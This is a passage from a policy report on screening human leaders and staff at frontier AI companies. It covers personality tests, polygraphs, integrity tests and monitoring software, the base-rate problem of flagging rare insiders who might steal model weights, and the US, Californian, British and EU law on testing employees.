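Google DeepMind is the only one of the five whose head answers to a manager within a larger company. That makes an ordinary suspension possible there, but the same question then applies to Alphabet's leaders.

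Founders defend special shares as a way to plan for the long term without pressure from investors. A good founder could use that freedom to delay a dangerous model that shareholders wanted released, but the same shares make a bad founder harder to stop. The case for screening is therefore strongest at companies with these shares, where nobody can require the founder to be screened.

### A test for "dark personalities"

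Five days after OpenAI fired Altman, the management professor Michael Watkins proposed checking the leaders themselves. His IMD article *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023) compares advanced AI to a potential weapon of mass destruction. It lists four "dark" traits of some chief executives: overconfident risk-taking, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people) and abusiveness. Watkins accepts that these traits can help an ordinary technology company but argues that they are too dangerous in AI. He wants leaders found to be making "dark decisions" barred from AI firms.

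He includes a sample questionnaire, which he says is not a real instrument. It has eight sections of five statements each, covering impulse control, mistrust, empathy, substance use, aggression, mood, anxiety and psychosis. He believes the first three sections alone would exclude leaders with dark personalities.

The items show how hard it would be to screen the person at the top. "I am a risk-taker" describes nearly everyone who has founded a company. "I worry a lot about making mistakes" counts against the respondent as a sign of anxiety, though many people would want exactly that worry in someone who runs a frontier lab. Another item is about suicidal thoughts, and leaders would learn to hide them, as pilots do. Anyone able to run an AI company could also work out the safe answers. Watkins says trained psychologists would do the assessment in practice, but they too would depend heavily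 on what the person chose to tell them.

His comparison with weapons programs is also less exact than it seems. The nuclear programs rely mainly on records and observed conduct, and none of them excludes people merely for being bold or self-regarding.

Watkins's remarks about Altman show the risk of informal judgments of this kind. Watkins questioned Altman's fitness because Altman said in a magazine profile that he kept guns, gold and gas masks for a disaster. Someone else could read the same statement as evidence that Altman takes catastrophe seriously.

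Still, Watkins's proposal to bar leaders over "dark decisions" is easier to defend than his test. A regulator can use documents and witnesses to investigate whether a chief executive hid a safety result or punished someone for reporting it, and the executive could respond to that evidence.

### What researchers know about narcissistic chief executives

Chief executives rarely agree to take personality tests for researchers, so most studies infer narcissism from public evidence. Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick (2007), in *It's All About Me*, studied 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. They measured narcissism by the size of the leader's photograph in the annual report, the leader's prominence in press releases, how often the leader said "I" and "me" in interviews, and the leader's pay compared with that of the next-highest-paid executive. Leaders who scored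 higher made more and bigger acquisitions, and their companies' results swung more widely. On average, though, their companies did no better or worse.

Other researchers have measured chief executives' narcissism by the size of their signatures or by employees' ratings. *See You in Court* (Charles O'Reilly, Bernadette Doerr and Jennifer Chatman, 2018) used employee ratings at 32 companies. Companies with more narcissistic leaders faced more lawsuits, and the suits lasted longer. In follow-up experiments, narcissistic people paid less attention to objective estimates of risk and were less willing to take expert advice.

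Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate (2008), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, classed chief executives as overconfident if they held their stock options long after a cautious person would have cashed them in, which suggests that they overrated their own company's prospects. These executives' odds of making an acquisition in a given year were 65 percent higher. But David Hirshleifer and colleagues (2012) found that companies with overconfident leaders also produced more patents in innovative industries, so a test that excluded such people would also exclude some leaders of inventive companies.

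The measures are too crude to judge an individual. A communications department may choose the photograph, and a board sets the pay. A company that already plans to expand may also hire a bold leader, so the leader's personality may not cause the acquisitions. None of these studies measured whether a leader ignored a safety warning. They compare averages across groups of companies, and many narcissistic leaders are still cautious, while many modest ones are reckless.

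The finding most relevant to AI, from Chatterjee and Hambrick's second study (2011), is that highly narcissistic chief executives adjusted their risk-taking less after poor results than others did and responded more to media praise. If that holds at AI companies, it would be unwise for safety results to reach the board only through the chief executive. The independent committee promised in the White House accord could receive them directly, whatever the leader's personality. So the research supports stronger checks on every leader, but not a ban on any personality type.

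### How Britain checks its bankers

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016. After the financial crisis, a parliamentary commission had found that senior bankers escaped blame by saying they hadn't known what was going on or that responsibility was shared. The new rules were meant to make those excuses harder to use.

The most senior people, including the chief executive, the chair and the heads of risk and finance, need approval from the regulators before they start. A bank applies to the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, or to the Financial Conduct Authority, depending on the post, and the two often decide jointly. The application includes references from past employers, a criminal records check and sometimes an interview. The regulators' fit-and-proper test covers honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial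 soundness.

Each senior manager also has a signed statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that person's area, the regulators can punish the manager personally when they can show that the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can face up to seven years in prison, although nobody had been prosecuted for this offence by 2025.

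Below this level, the bank itself must certify every year that staff who could do significant harm are fit and proper. They include those who approve the use of a trading algorithm or a major change to one. A new employer must also ask for references covering the past six years, so a trader can't easily hide a record of misconduct by moving to a rival.

An earlier version of the test failed badly on both competence and conduct. In 2010 regulators approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with little experience of banking, as chair of the Co-operative Bank after a 90-minute interview. The bank nearly collapsed in 2013. Later that year a newspaper filmed Flowers buying drugs, and he pleaded guilty to possession. Candidates now face harder questions about competence, but still no medical examination or drug test.

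British bank regulation has a mixed record of screening people at the top. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but they left him in the job. He stepped down in 2021 after regulators shared preliminary findings about how he had described his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The Financial Conduct Authority later decided to fine him and ban him from senior posts in finance for letting Barclays send it a misleading letter about the relationship. Staley challenged the decision, and in June 2025 a tribunal upheld the ban but reduced the fine to £1.1 million. The regulators could punish a bank's chief executive, and he had an independent hearing, but the ban took effect long after he had left.

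Technology executives can be liable too. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration in 2018. He had relied on the supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly. A research lead at an AI company has no comparable duty to check a weak safety result before accepting it.

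Most of the evidence that the regime works comes from the people it covers. In the Prudential Regulation Authority's 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the senior managers surveyed said it had improved individual behavior. They were answering their own regulator, and no similar group of banks operated without the rules. Enforcement cases are few, which could mean managers are behaving better or that cases are hard to prove. Regulators also refuse few applicants, partly because doubtful candidates tend to withdraw first.

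Banks complain about delay and paperwork, and the government partly agrees. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the yearly certification rules from legislation, so that regulators could design something lighter, and requiring advance approval for fewer posts. Its stated aim was to halve the burden. The proposals would keep the duty to take reasonable steps and prior approval for the most important roles.

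An AI company could assign duties to named people at any time. Carlucci and colleagues could not find anyone at frontier companies who was named as having the power to pause internal AI use, and a signed statement of responsibilities would have to name that person. But prior approval works only where a company needs permission to operate, as a British bank does, and an AI company needs no license to begin a training run.

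British law also covers controlling owners. Anyone who wants to acquire 10 percent or more of a bank first needs approval from the regulators, who consider the buyer's reputation as well as their finances. A founder with Musk's share of the votes would need approval both as an owner and as chief executive, and the shareholders could not waive either check.

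## How well can screening predict rare harm?

Regulators of banks, reactors and airlines sometimes misjudge people. How often they do depends on the quality of the test, but even more on how common the problem is. Very few people would ever steal a frontier model or sabotage a training run, so most of the people a company's test flagged would be safe.

### One test, two problems

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 staff, 2 of whom would do serious harm if they got the chance. Its screening test catches 80 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Nobody knows the real numbers.

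On average, the test flags 1.6 of the 2 dangerous people. It also flags 5 percent of the 1,998 safe people, or about 100. Fewer than 2 percent of the people it flags are dangerous.

Now suppose the company uses an equally accurate test to look for impairment, and 8 percent of the staff, or 160 people, are impaired. The test flags 128 of them and wrongly flags 92 of the other 1,840. This time about 58 percent of the flags are right.

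The wrong flags come from people who don't have the problem. When nearly everyone is safe, even 5 percent of the safe people far outnumber the dangerous ones. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (s × p) ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of people who have the problem. The test catches a share *s* of those people and wrongly flags a share *f* of everyone else.

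A flag multiplies the odds that someone has the problem by *s* ÷ *f*, which is 16 in this example. Odds of 1 to 999 become 16 to 999, or about 1 chance in 63, and odds of 8 to 92 become 128 to 92. For half the flags to be right, the problem would have to affect about 6 percent of staff, or the test would have to flag only one safe person in 1,250.

Passing the test doesn't mean much either. It lowers the chance that a given employee is dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,750.

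### What the polygraph studies measured

A polygraph records heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. Liars often react to the questions, but so do truthful people who fear that the examiner won't believe them. After the Energy Department began testing staff at its weapons laboratories, it asked for a scientific review, which became the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003).

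The committee used 57 studies to estimate accuracy. All of them concerned specific incidents, typically mock crimes, so the researchers had a definite lie to look for. Examiners did much better than chance, but far from perfectly, with people who hadn't learned how to beat the test. A screening examiner has to ask vaguer questions, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. Only one field study dealt directly with screening job applicants, and it was flawed. The committee concluded that polygraphs are almost certainly less accurate in screening than in investigating a known incident.

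It then worked through an example with an imaginary test that was more accurate than its estimate of what the polygraph could achieve. The test scored 0.90 on an accuracy index where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. An agency gives this test to 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. The examiner can set a suspicious threshold, which catches most spies, or a friendly one, which avoids flagging most loyal employees. The last column applies the same test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty.

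| Threshold | Spies caught, of 10 | Loyal staff flagged, of 9,990 | Flags that are right | Flags that are right among suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% | 83% |
| Friendly | 2 | 39 | 5% | 98% |

The committee called this an unacceptable choice for screening the Energy Department's staff. Its hypothetical test wrongly flags 16 percent of loyal people at the suspicious setting, so the 5 percent in the AI company example is generous. At the higher rate, the company would flag about 320 safe people.

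Agencies seem to have preferred lenient polygraph tests. In one set of 8,784 Defense Department examinations, only 3 percent of people showed a significant reaction or volunteered substantive information. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, spied for Moscow for many years, and the National Research Council estimated that three such tests over 15 years would probably not have exposed him before he did considerable damage. Yet officials at several agencies told the council's committee that they regarded a person who passed as cleared.

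Polygraphs have two other weaknesses that matter for AI companies. A spy can learn to distort the readings. There is also evidence that truthful people may react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatized group or are already under suspicion. Many AI researchers were born abroad, and some are already under suspicion because of it.

Later research hasn't strengthened the case for the polygraph. Its supporters claim accuracy of 90 percent or more, but Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) reviewed the newer studies and concluded that their quality had changed little and that the 2003 findings still stood.

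The recent paper *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph* reports polygraph tests of 39 people, about half of whom had concealed knowledge of a crime. The examiner correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty people and 15 of 17 innocent people, or 88 percent, after excluding five people who seemed to be distorting the readings, two of them innocent. Counting all five as failures lowers the figure to 77 percent. The method also depends on details that only a guilty person would recognize, so it can't be used to predict whether someone will commit sabotage next year.

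Polygraphs make more sense when something has already happened. In September 2026, investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Pentagon's Joint Staff to find people who had leaked to journalists (Loving 2026, *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*). If exactly one of the 50 was a leaker, the illustrative test would probably flag that person along with two or three innocent colleagues, so about one flag in four would be right. A flag might help an investigator decide whom to look at next, but it would be a poor reason to end someone's career.

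### Questionnaires and background checks

Some employers use honesty questionnaires called integrity tests. Researchers usually report the accuracy of these tests as a correlation, where 0 means the score is useless and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The correlation depends heavily on what they compare the score with.

*The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) combined many earlier studies and found a correlation of .42 between test scores and the misconduct that employees admitted to. The correlation with misconduct in employers' records was .15, which accounts for about 2 percent of the differences between people. For misconduct reported by others, it was .11. People who are candid on the test are probably candid about their misconduct too, which would inflate the .42 figure. For job performance, studies by the tests' publishers found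 a correlation of .27 and studies by other researchers found .12.

*Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) drew on 665 results and found a correlation of .41 between test scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance. Ones, Schmidt and Viswesvaran (2012) defended the tests against the newer analysis, arguing that it covered only part of the evidence and included scales that weren't integrity tests. Whichever side is right, both measured ordinary misconduct and performance, not espionage or sabotage.

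A test that correlates weakly with misconduct can still help a shop that hires hundreds of cashiers a year. Sackett, in *Integrity Testing for Personnel Selection*, explains that employers justify these tests by results across a whole workforce, and that the method assumes more applicants than openings. A lab that needs someone to run its storage cluster, by contrast, is filling one job from the few people who can do it.

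Other psychological tests have also proved less predictive under scrutiny. Eleven early studies of a test of hidden aggression gave a combined correlation of .44 with the outcomes it was meant to predict. *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning Tests of Aggression* covered more than twice as many people and found a correlation of .16 with misconduct at work, and .10 for the version on sale.

Background investigations have even less research behind them. The National Research Council found little scientific evidence that they identify security threats, though it noted that ordinary investigation, rather than the polygraph, had caught the government spies whose cases are public. Checks with former employers correlated at best modestly with later job performance. One police recruitment program that combined background checks with polygraphs rejected 1,626 of 2,711 applicants (60 percent).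 The program had to relax its standards to fill its posts because most applicants had used illegal drugs at some time.

A full police background investigation often takes 40 hours or more. At that rate, an AI company would need about 4,000 hours, or two investigators working for a year, to properly investigate the roughly 100 people its test had flagged.

### Software that watches staff

Unlike an entry test, monitoring software tracks behavior as it happens, so it can detect an engineer who turned against the company last month. But it also checks people far more often. Suppose it checks 2,000 people every working day and wrongly flags one safe person in a thousand each time. It would produce about two false alarms a day, or 500 a year. Investigators who clear 500 people in a row may not examine the next one carefully.

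Much of the published research on such software can't show how well it would work in a real company. Researchers often test it on simulated logs from Carnegie Mellon University that include fictional insiders. A high score on these logs means that the software found the behavior their designers imagined. Real companies' records are also incomplete, because a company doesn't know about the insiders it has missed.

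Biometric Update's *Eye movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon's vetting modernization* describes an automated Pentagon system that will combine insider-threat reports, personnel records and alerts from continuous vetting. Budget documents for 2026 also mention collecting data from a lie-detection method based on eye movements.

Sternstein (2026), in *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?*, reports that officials had also been preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from a person's words, voice and face. Lawyers, scientists and AI auditors objected that the tools lacked scientific support and would compound errors. The agency that handles security clearances then said its current polygraph research used no large language models and no analysis of voices or facial expressions. It didn't address other models in its slides that look for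 deceptive patterns in speech and writing.

Older voice-stress devices did about as well as guessing, both in tests with mock crimes and in a field trial with Michigan police. AI voice analysis may find patterns those devices missed, but showing that would require testing it on people whose honesty researchers had established independently, and such people are as hard to find now as they were in 2003.

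Software could make polygraph scoring more consistent because fatigue and personal dislike don't affect it. *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* describes one such effort. But consistent scoring can still be wrong, for example if the program scores signs of fear as signs of guilt.

### Can weak signals add up?

Supporters of screening can fairly object that nobody proposes to rely on a single test. If the company in the example ran several tests, each as accurate as the original and with independent errors, the results would be very different.

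| How the company combines tests | Dangerous people flagged, of 2 | Safe people flagged, of 1,998 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 1.6 | 100 | 1.6% |
| Two tests, flagging people who fail both | 1.3 | 5 | 20% |
| Three tests, flagging people who fail all | 1.0 | 0.25 | 80% |
| Two tests, flagging people who fail either | 1.9 | 195 | 1% |

Three independent tests would be an advance, even though they would miss half the dangerous people. But the tests may not be independent. An anxious person may do badly in both a polygraph examination and an interview for the same reason, and a polished spy may do well in both. If half the safe people who failed the first test also failed the second, 50 safe people would remain flagged, and only about 2.5 percent of the flags would be correct.

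Doctors solve this problem by following a cheap scan with a biopsy, which is much more accurate. The National Research Council found no similar follow-up test for identifying spies, and no study of how much a polygraph adds to a background check.

### Talking to people instead of dismissing them

Wrongly flagging someone does much less damage if it leads only to a conversation. The 2003 committee took this view and recommended that agencies, if they used polygraphs at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

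Following up with the person is often a good second test for impairment. A manager can ask an exhausted engineer how long they have been on shift, and a doctor can examine someone who seems unwell.

Screening works badly for disloyalty. At the Energy Department, follow-up investigations almost always cleared people who had not confessed to anything. Most of them were surely innocent, but a spy who stayed calm would have been cleared too.

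The conversation may also lead to harm. A 2025 commentary in Defense One describes agencies that stopped clearances after an examiner noticed strong reactions, though nobody ever documented disqualifying conduct. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, which left the officers effectively suspended, some for years. A company that promises only to talk needs a deadline for closing each case and a rule about what stays on file.

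### Does screening deter people?

Screening might work without catching anyone, because it might lead a would-be spy to apply elsewhere or a tempted employee to think again. Deterring one of the two dangerous people in the example would do more good than many tests.

The 2003 committee thought polygraphs probably do deter some people and prompt others to confess. Security officials told it that the polygraph revealed more disqualifying conduct than background checks. But the committee was struck by how little research there was on deterrence, and it couldn't tell whether the confessions came from the test's accuracy or its reputation. If they came from its reputation, an agency that told its staff the true error rate would lose some of the benefit.

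Drug tests and access logs can deter even people who have read the research on how well they work. A thief who knows that the system records every request to read the model weights has good reason to be afraid.

Deterrence may work on someone who wants money and expects to be caught, but it would do little to stop a committed ideologue or a person in the middle of a breakdown. Screening also puts off safe applicants who dislike the idea of a lie detector, and managers may relax other precautions because they trust it. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology has warned that a business could introduce an integrity test, switch off its video cameras and end up with more theft.

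### Changes that colleagues notice

Colleagues see someone every day, so they can compare the person's behavior with last year's rather than with a population average. If a usually careful administrator starts copying files at night and avoiding friends, the change may be worth asking about, even if every questionnaire score is normal.

In safety-sensitive jobs, drug tests that employers ordered because of someone's behavior were positive more than six times as often as random ones. If colleagues' worries were equally informative about sabotage, which nobody has shown, a report would raise the chance that someone was dangerous from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 150. If that person then failed the illustrative test, the chance would rise to about 1 in 10.

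A one-in-ten chance is enough to justify suspending someone's access for a week while somebody checks the logs. Formal tests are best used on people who have already given cause for concern, because testing everyone wastes most of the effort on people nobody doubted.

### The cost of losing safe people

If the company dismissed everyone its single test flagged, it would lose about 62 safe employees for each dangerous one it removed. Someone who believes that one saboteur could cause a catastrophe might accept that loss.

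Wrongly flagging people does the most harm in the jobs where a dangerous person could do the most damage. In a group of twenty administrators with access to the weights, each round of testing would wrongly flag one person on average, with a 64 percent chance of wrongly flagging at least one. The chance that the group contains a dangerous person is about 2 percent. Unlike the armed forces, the company may have no trained replacement for someone it removes, and overworked colleagues would make more mistakes.

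Repeating the test makes this worse. If its errors were independent, five yearly rounds would wrongly flag about 23 percent of safe staff at least once. Otherwise, the same safe people would tend to fail repeatedly.

The 2003 committee pointed out that a false alarm does less harm before someone is hired and trained than afterwards. An AI company could therefore be strict when it chooses people for the small group with access to the weights, since a safe engineer who was wrongly rejected would lose one assignment. For people already in the group, a short pause on full pay would do less harm than removal. The committee also welcomed changes to the work itself that make spying harder to do and easier to detect. A two-person rule for exporting the weights would do both.

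## What may an employer lawfully ask, and who keeps the answers?

American law gives an AI company the most freedom to examine people after it has chosen them for a job and before they start work, which is also when a false alarm does the least harm. Once they start, the company needs a specific reason to ask about their health. A federal screening rule would remove many of these limits, but it would also bring in constitutional limits, which mostly don't apply to private employers.

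### Three stages under the disability law

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 applies to employers with at least 15 employees, and its rules on medical questions protect everyone, disabled or not. Employers used to ask about illness on application forms, so rejected applicants couldn't tell whether illness was the reason. Congress responded by separating medical information from the rest of the hiring decision. The Act is in the U.S. Code under the title *The Public Health and Welfare*.

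Before making an offer, an employer may not ask about disabilities or require a medical examination, even if the answer bears on the job. The EEOC, which enforces the law, says in its *Enforcement Guidance* (1995) that an interviewer may ask whether applicants have ever used illegal drugs but not how often, because the frequency could reveal a past addiction. The employer also may not ask a former boss questions it couldn't ask the applicant. A psychological test counts as medical if it could help diagnose a mental disorder, but a test that measures only honesty doesn't. An AI company could therefore give applicants an integrity test, but not a questionnaire like the one Watkins sketched, which has sections on mood, anxiety and psychosis.

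After a conditional offer, the employer may ask almost anything about the person's own health, as long as it asks everyone entering the same kind of job. A separate law bars questions about family medical history. The offer must be real, so the employer should normally finish its reference and record checks first. If it then rejects someone because of a disability, it must show that its reason is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". If the reason is safety, it must show that the person poses a "direct threat", meaning a significant risk of substantial harm that no reasonable adjustment to the job would sufficiently reduce.

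According to the EEOC's *Questions and Answers*, before asking a current employee medical questions, an employer must reasonably believe, from objective evidence about that person, that a medical condition will keep them from doing the essential parts of the job or make them a direct threat. A colleague's report can supply the evidence, but the employer should first consider how well the colleague knows the employee and how the colleague learned of the problem.

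| | Before an offer | After an offer | On the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test for illegal drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes, though state law may forbid it |
| Honesty questionnaire | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alcohol test | No | Yes, if everyone in the same job takes it | Mainly when the company reasonably believes someone has been drinking at work |
| Questions about medicines or mental illness | No | Yes, if everyone in the same job gets them | Only with objective evidence, with a narrow exception for public safety jobs |

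The EEOC treats an employee who applies for a different job at the same company as an applicant. A lab could therefore create a separate job for work with access to the model weights and make every offer conditional on a medical examination. It couldn't require the same examination of people already doing that work. A board could likewise make a medical examination a condition of appointing its next chief executive, but it would struggle to require one of the current chief executive without evidence of a problem.

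### Is a training run a matter of public safety?

Employers may require regular medical examinations only in jobs that affect public safety, and the EEOC's examples are police officers, firefighters and airline pilots. Even then, the examination must address a specific risk. A police department may check its officers' eyesight but may not test them for HIV.

An AI company would argue that its administrators are more like pilots than office workers. One difficulty is that the ADA's safety defense refers to a threat to other people "in the workplace", while the victims of a stolen model would probably be strangers far away. This may not defeat the argument, because another part of the act defines a direct threat without those words, and the people most at risk from a sick pilot are passengers.

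An employer would have more trouble showing that harm is likely. The EEOC's interpretive guidance, reproduced by the compliance website Corada, tells employers to weigh how long the risk will last, how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how soon it could happen. For a mental illness, they must also identify the specific behavior that creates the threat. EEOC's *Use of Codeine, Oxycodone, and Other Opioids* rules out removing people over "remote or speculative risks". A catastrophe would be very severe, but a test whose flags are right less than 2 percent of the time would be very weak evidence that one is likely. The company would also have trouble linking depression to the harm, because depression doesn't make people steal model weights.

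The law gives a company more freedom when it acts on conduct. If an exhausted engineer keeps making dangerous mistakes and refuses to see a doctor, the company may discipline the engineer for the mistakes. It may ask anyone how they are feeling. It can also limit working hours or require two people to approve an export of the weights, without asking about anybody's health. The meaning of "business necessity" is still contested, as in the suit over Yale New Haven's tests of older doctors.

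### Prescriptions and past addiction

The ADA doesn't protect people who currently use drugs illegally, and it doesn't treat a test for illegal drugs as a medical examination. But it protects people who have recovered from addiction and people in supervised treatment who have stopped using. The company may test them to confirm that they remain drug-free. It may also hold an employee with alcoholism to the same standards of work and behavior as everyone else.

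Someone who takes methadone as prescribed for opioid addiction is using it legally, and an employer can refuse them a job over it only if they can't do the job safely and effectively or another federal law disqualifies them. Employers should also give anyone who tests positive a chance to explain, since an engineer who takes a prescribed stimulant may test positive for amphetamines. In federally regulated transport jobs, the employee can talk to a physician called a medical review officer before the employer gets the result, according to SAMHSA's *Considerations for Safety and Security-sensitive Industries*. An AI company could copy this step and never learn of a legitimate prescription.

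### Lie detectors

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using polygraphs and other lie detectors. Only the federal government can use the Act's national security exemption, according to eCFR's *Exemptions*. Federal officials may test employees of Pentagon contractors for counterintelligence purposes, so an AI engineer whose company has a defense contract could face a government polygraph, but the company couldn't run one itself for the same purpose.

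A company may ask an employee to take a polygraph during an investigation of a specific loss, such as theft of trade secrets, if the employee had access to what was lost and the company reasonably suspects that person. It must explain the incident and its suspicion in writing at least 48 hours before the test. If someone copied a lab's weights and twenty administrators had access to them, that access alone wouldn't justify testing all twenty, but a log showing that one of them had opened the storage system outside permitted hours might justify testing that one. The exemption covers only polygraphs, so a lab couldn't instead use software that claims to detect lies in a person's voice.

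### California, and questions about foreign ties

California's constitution protects privacy against private employers as well as the government. In 1990 a state appeals court upheld an award of about $485,000 to Barbara Luck, a computer programmer whom the Southern Pacific railroad had fired for refusing a random urine test. The railroad's safety argument didn't apply to her desk job. Later rulings have made privacy claims harder to win, but random testing is still legally risky for California employers outside safety-sensitive work. An AI lab that tested its programmers at random would have to persuade a court that their work can now be dangerous enough to justify it.

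Since 2024 California has also barred most employers from penalizing staff for using cannabis away from work, except in jobs that require a federal background investigation or clearance. Employers may not ask for applicants' personal social media accounts, so they could follow only part of Evanoff's advice to vet people's social media. They may not ask about convictions before a conditional offer, or control their staff's political activities.

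Financial checks are easier. California restricts employers' use of credit reports but exempts jobs with access to trade secrets, which should include model weights. The state's rules on outside investigations remain an obstacle to counterintelligence checks, and Just Security suggests that Congress override those rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave them in place for everyone else.

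Questions about foreign ties carry a risk of illegal discrimination. Federal civil rights law bars discrimination by national origin. Immigration law also bars most employers from rejecting citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. Employers may restrict a job to citizens where a law, regulation or government contract requires it, but a company's own worries about spying don't justify the restriction.

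In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum by wrongly claiming that export rules required this. SpaceX challenged the proceedings as unconstitutional, and the department dropped the case in 2025. An AI company that asks about foreign contacts would be much safer legally if it asked everyone in the same role. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order restricting foreign access to two Anthropic models was legally binding until officials lifted it.

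### What a federal mandate would change

The ADA names three agencies whose drug and alcohol standards employers in certain industries may enforce: the Defense Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Transportation Department. EEOC's *Medical examinations and inquiries specifically permitted* (2024) also gives employers a defense when another federal law requires what they did. For AI, Congress could add an agency to that list or pass a law requiring screening.

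The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, applies when the government orders a company to test its staff. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required private railroads to take blood and urine samples after serious accidents and allowed them to test workers who broke certain safety rules. The Court held that the amendment covered even the optional tests, because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and claimed a right to the results. A nominally voluntary federal program for AI labs could be covered for the same reasons. The Court still upheld the tests without requiring suspicion of individual workers, because an impaired railroad worker could cause great loss of life before anyone noticed a problem.

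On the same day, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* by five votes to four. The Customs Service had begun testing employees who sought certain jobs, and only 5 of 3,600 had tested positive. The majority allowed the tests for jobs that involved seizing drugs or carrying guns, reasoning that the program was meant to deter drug users from applying as well as to catch them. Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the government hadn't cited a single case in which drug use had caused the harms it feared.

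In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Von Raab* (1989), the Supreme Court sent back the question of whether the Customs Service could drug-test staff who handled classified material, because the Service's list seemed to include baggage clerks and animal caretakers. A rule for the few people who can export model weights would probably hold up better than one for everyone at a lab. A rule for chief executives would also need evidence of a real danger. In 1997 the Court struck down a Georgia law that made candidates for state office pass a drug test, because the state had not shown such a danger. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs*, a general wish for honest or efficient staff has usually not been enough to justify testing.

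The U.S. government has more freedom to question workers than to test their urine. In the Supreme Court's *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), 28 contract workers at a NASA laboratory objected to questions about drug treatment and to open-ended questions for their references. They said the government had sought information on matters from their finances to their sex lives, according to ABA Journal's *Is There a Right of Informational Privacy?*. The Court ruled against them 8–0. It assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information, but held that the government didn't have to prove its questions were necessary. It relied partly on the Privacy Act's limits on what federal agencies may disclose. The act generally doesn't cover files that a private company keeps for itself, so a screening mandate that left the answers with AI companies would lack one of the protections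 the Court relied on.

A clearance requirement would give AI staff the least protection. Thomas Egan lost his job as a laborer at a Navy submarine base when the Navy denied him a clearance, citing his criminal record, his failure to disclose some convictions, and his own statements about past drinking problems. In *Department of Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could review whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether it had judged him correctly. Courts have since refused to hear many discrimination claims that would require second-guessing a clearance decision, though they can still hear some constitutional claims. An engineer who could contest a company's medical judgment under the ADA might have no way to contest the same judgment in a clearance decision. Congress or an agency could still provide a hearing,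 as the Energy Department does.

### Europe and Britain

Google DeepMind is based in London, and other leading American labs have offices in Britain and the European Union. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain has kept in modified form, bans processing health data, with exceptions that include some for employment law and occupational medicine. An employee's consent is seldom a sound legal basis for processing data, because regulators doubt that people can freely refuse their employer. Companies may process criminal records only under official control or where national law allows it. American practice relies much more on signed consent forms.

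Europe permits testing in dangerous workplaces. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a complaint by an office cleaner at a Swedish nuclear plant who objected to compulsory drug tests. But the EU's AI Act bans using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so a lab in Paris would have great difficulty using software that judges staff by their faces or voices.

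British law bars most health questions before a job offer, as the ADA does, but it exempts vetting for national security. If an employer wants a report from an employee's own doctor, the employee must agree and may read the report before the employer does. In France, an occupational doctor tells the employer whether a worker is fit for the job and keeps the diagnosis confidential.

Regulators can fine companies heavily for keeping too much personal information about their staff. In 2020 the data protection authority in Hamburg fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million over files on hundreds of staff at a service center in Nuremberg. Managers had written up conversations about illnesses, family troubles and religious beliefs, and as many as 50 managers could read the notes. The practice became known after a technical error briefly made the files visible to the whole company.

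### Twenty-two million files

The NASA workers also worried that their answers might leak, but the Supreme Court held that the mere possibility of a security failure was no reason to reject the checks. Four years later, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen its records. The thefts affected about 22 million people, according to *NASA v. Nelson*, a page by the privacy group EPIC.

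Most of the victims, about 21.5 million, had personal information in background investigation files. These files included clearance questionnaires, with questions about mental health treatment, drug use, debts and foreign contacts, and some held investigators' interview notes. About 1.8 million of the victims were not applicants themselves, but mostly applicants' spouses or partners. The thieves also took 5.6 million sets of fingerprints, which nobody can change. American officials blamed hackers in China, and the Chinese government denied responsibility.

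A foreign intelligence service could use such a file to find people with secrets or debts. If an AI company collected the same material about the few people who can access its weights, the list would be much shorter and more useful to that service. Companies that don't yet claim to keep skilled insiders away from the weights can't assume they could keep them out of the personnel system.

### Keeping less

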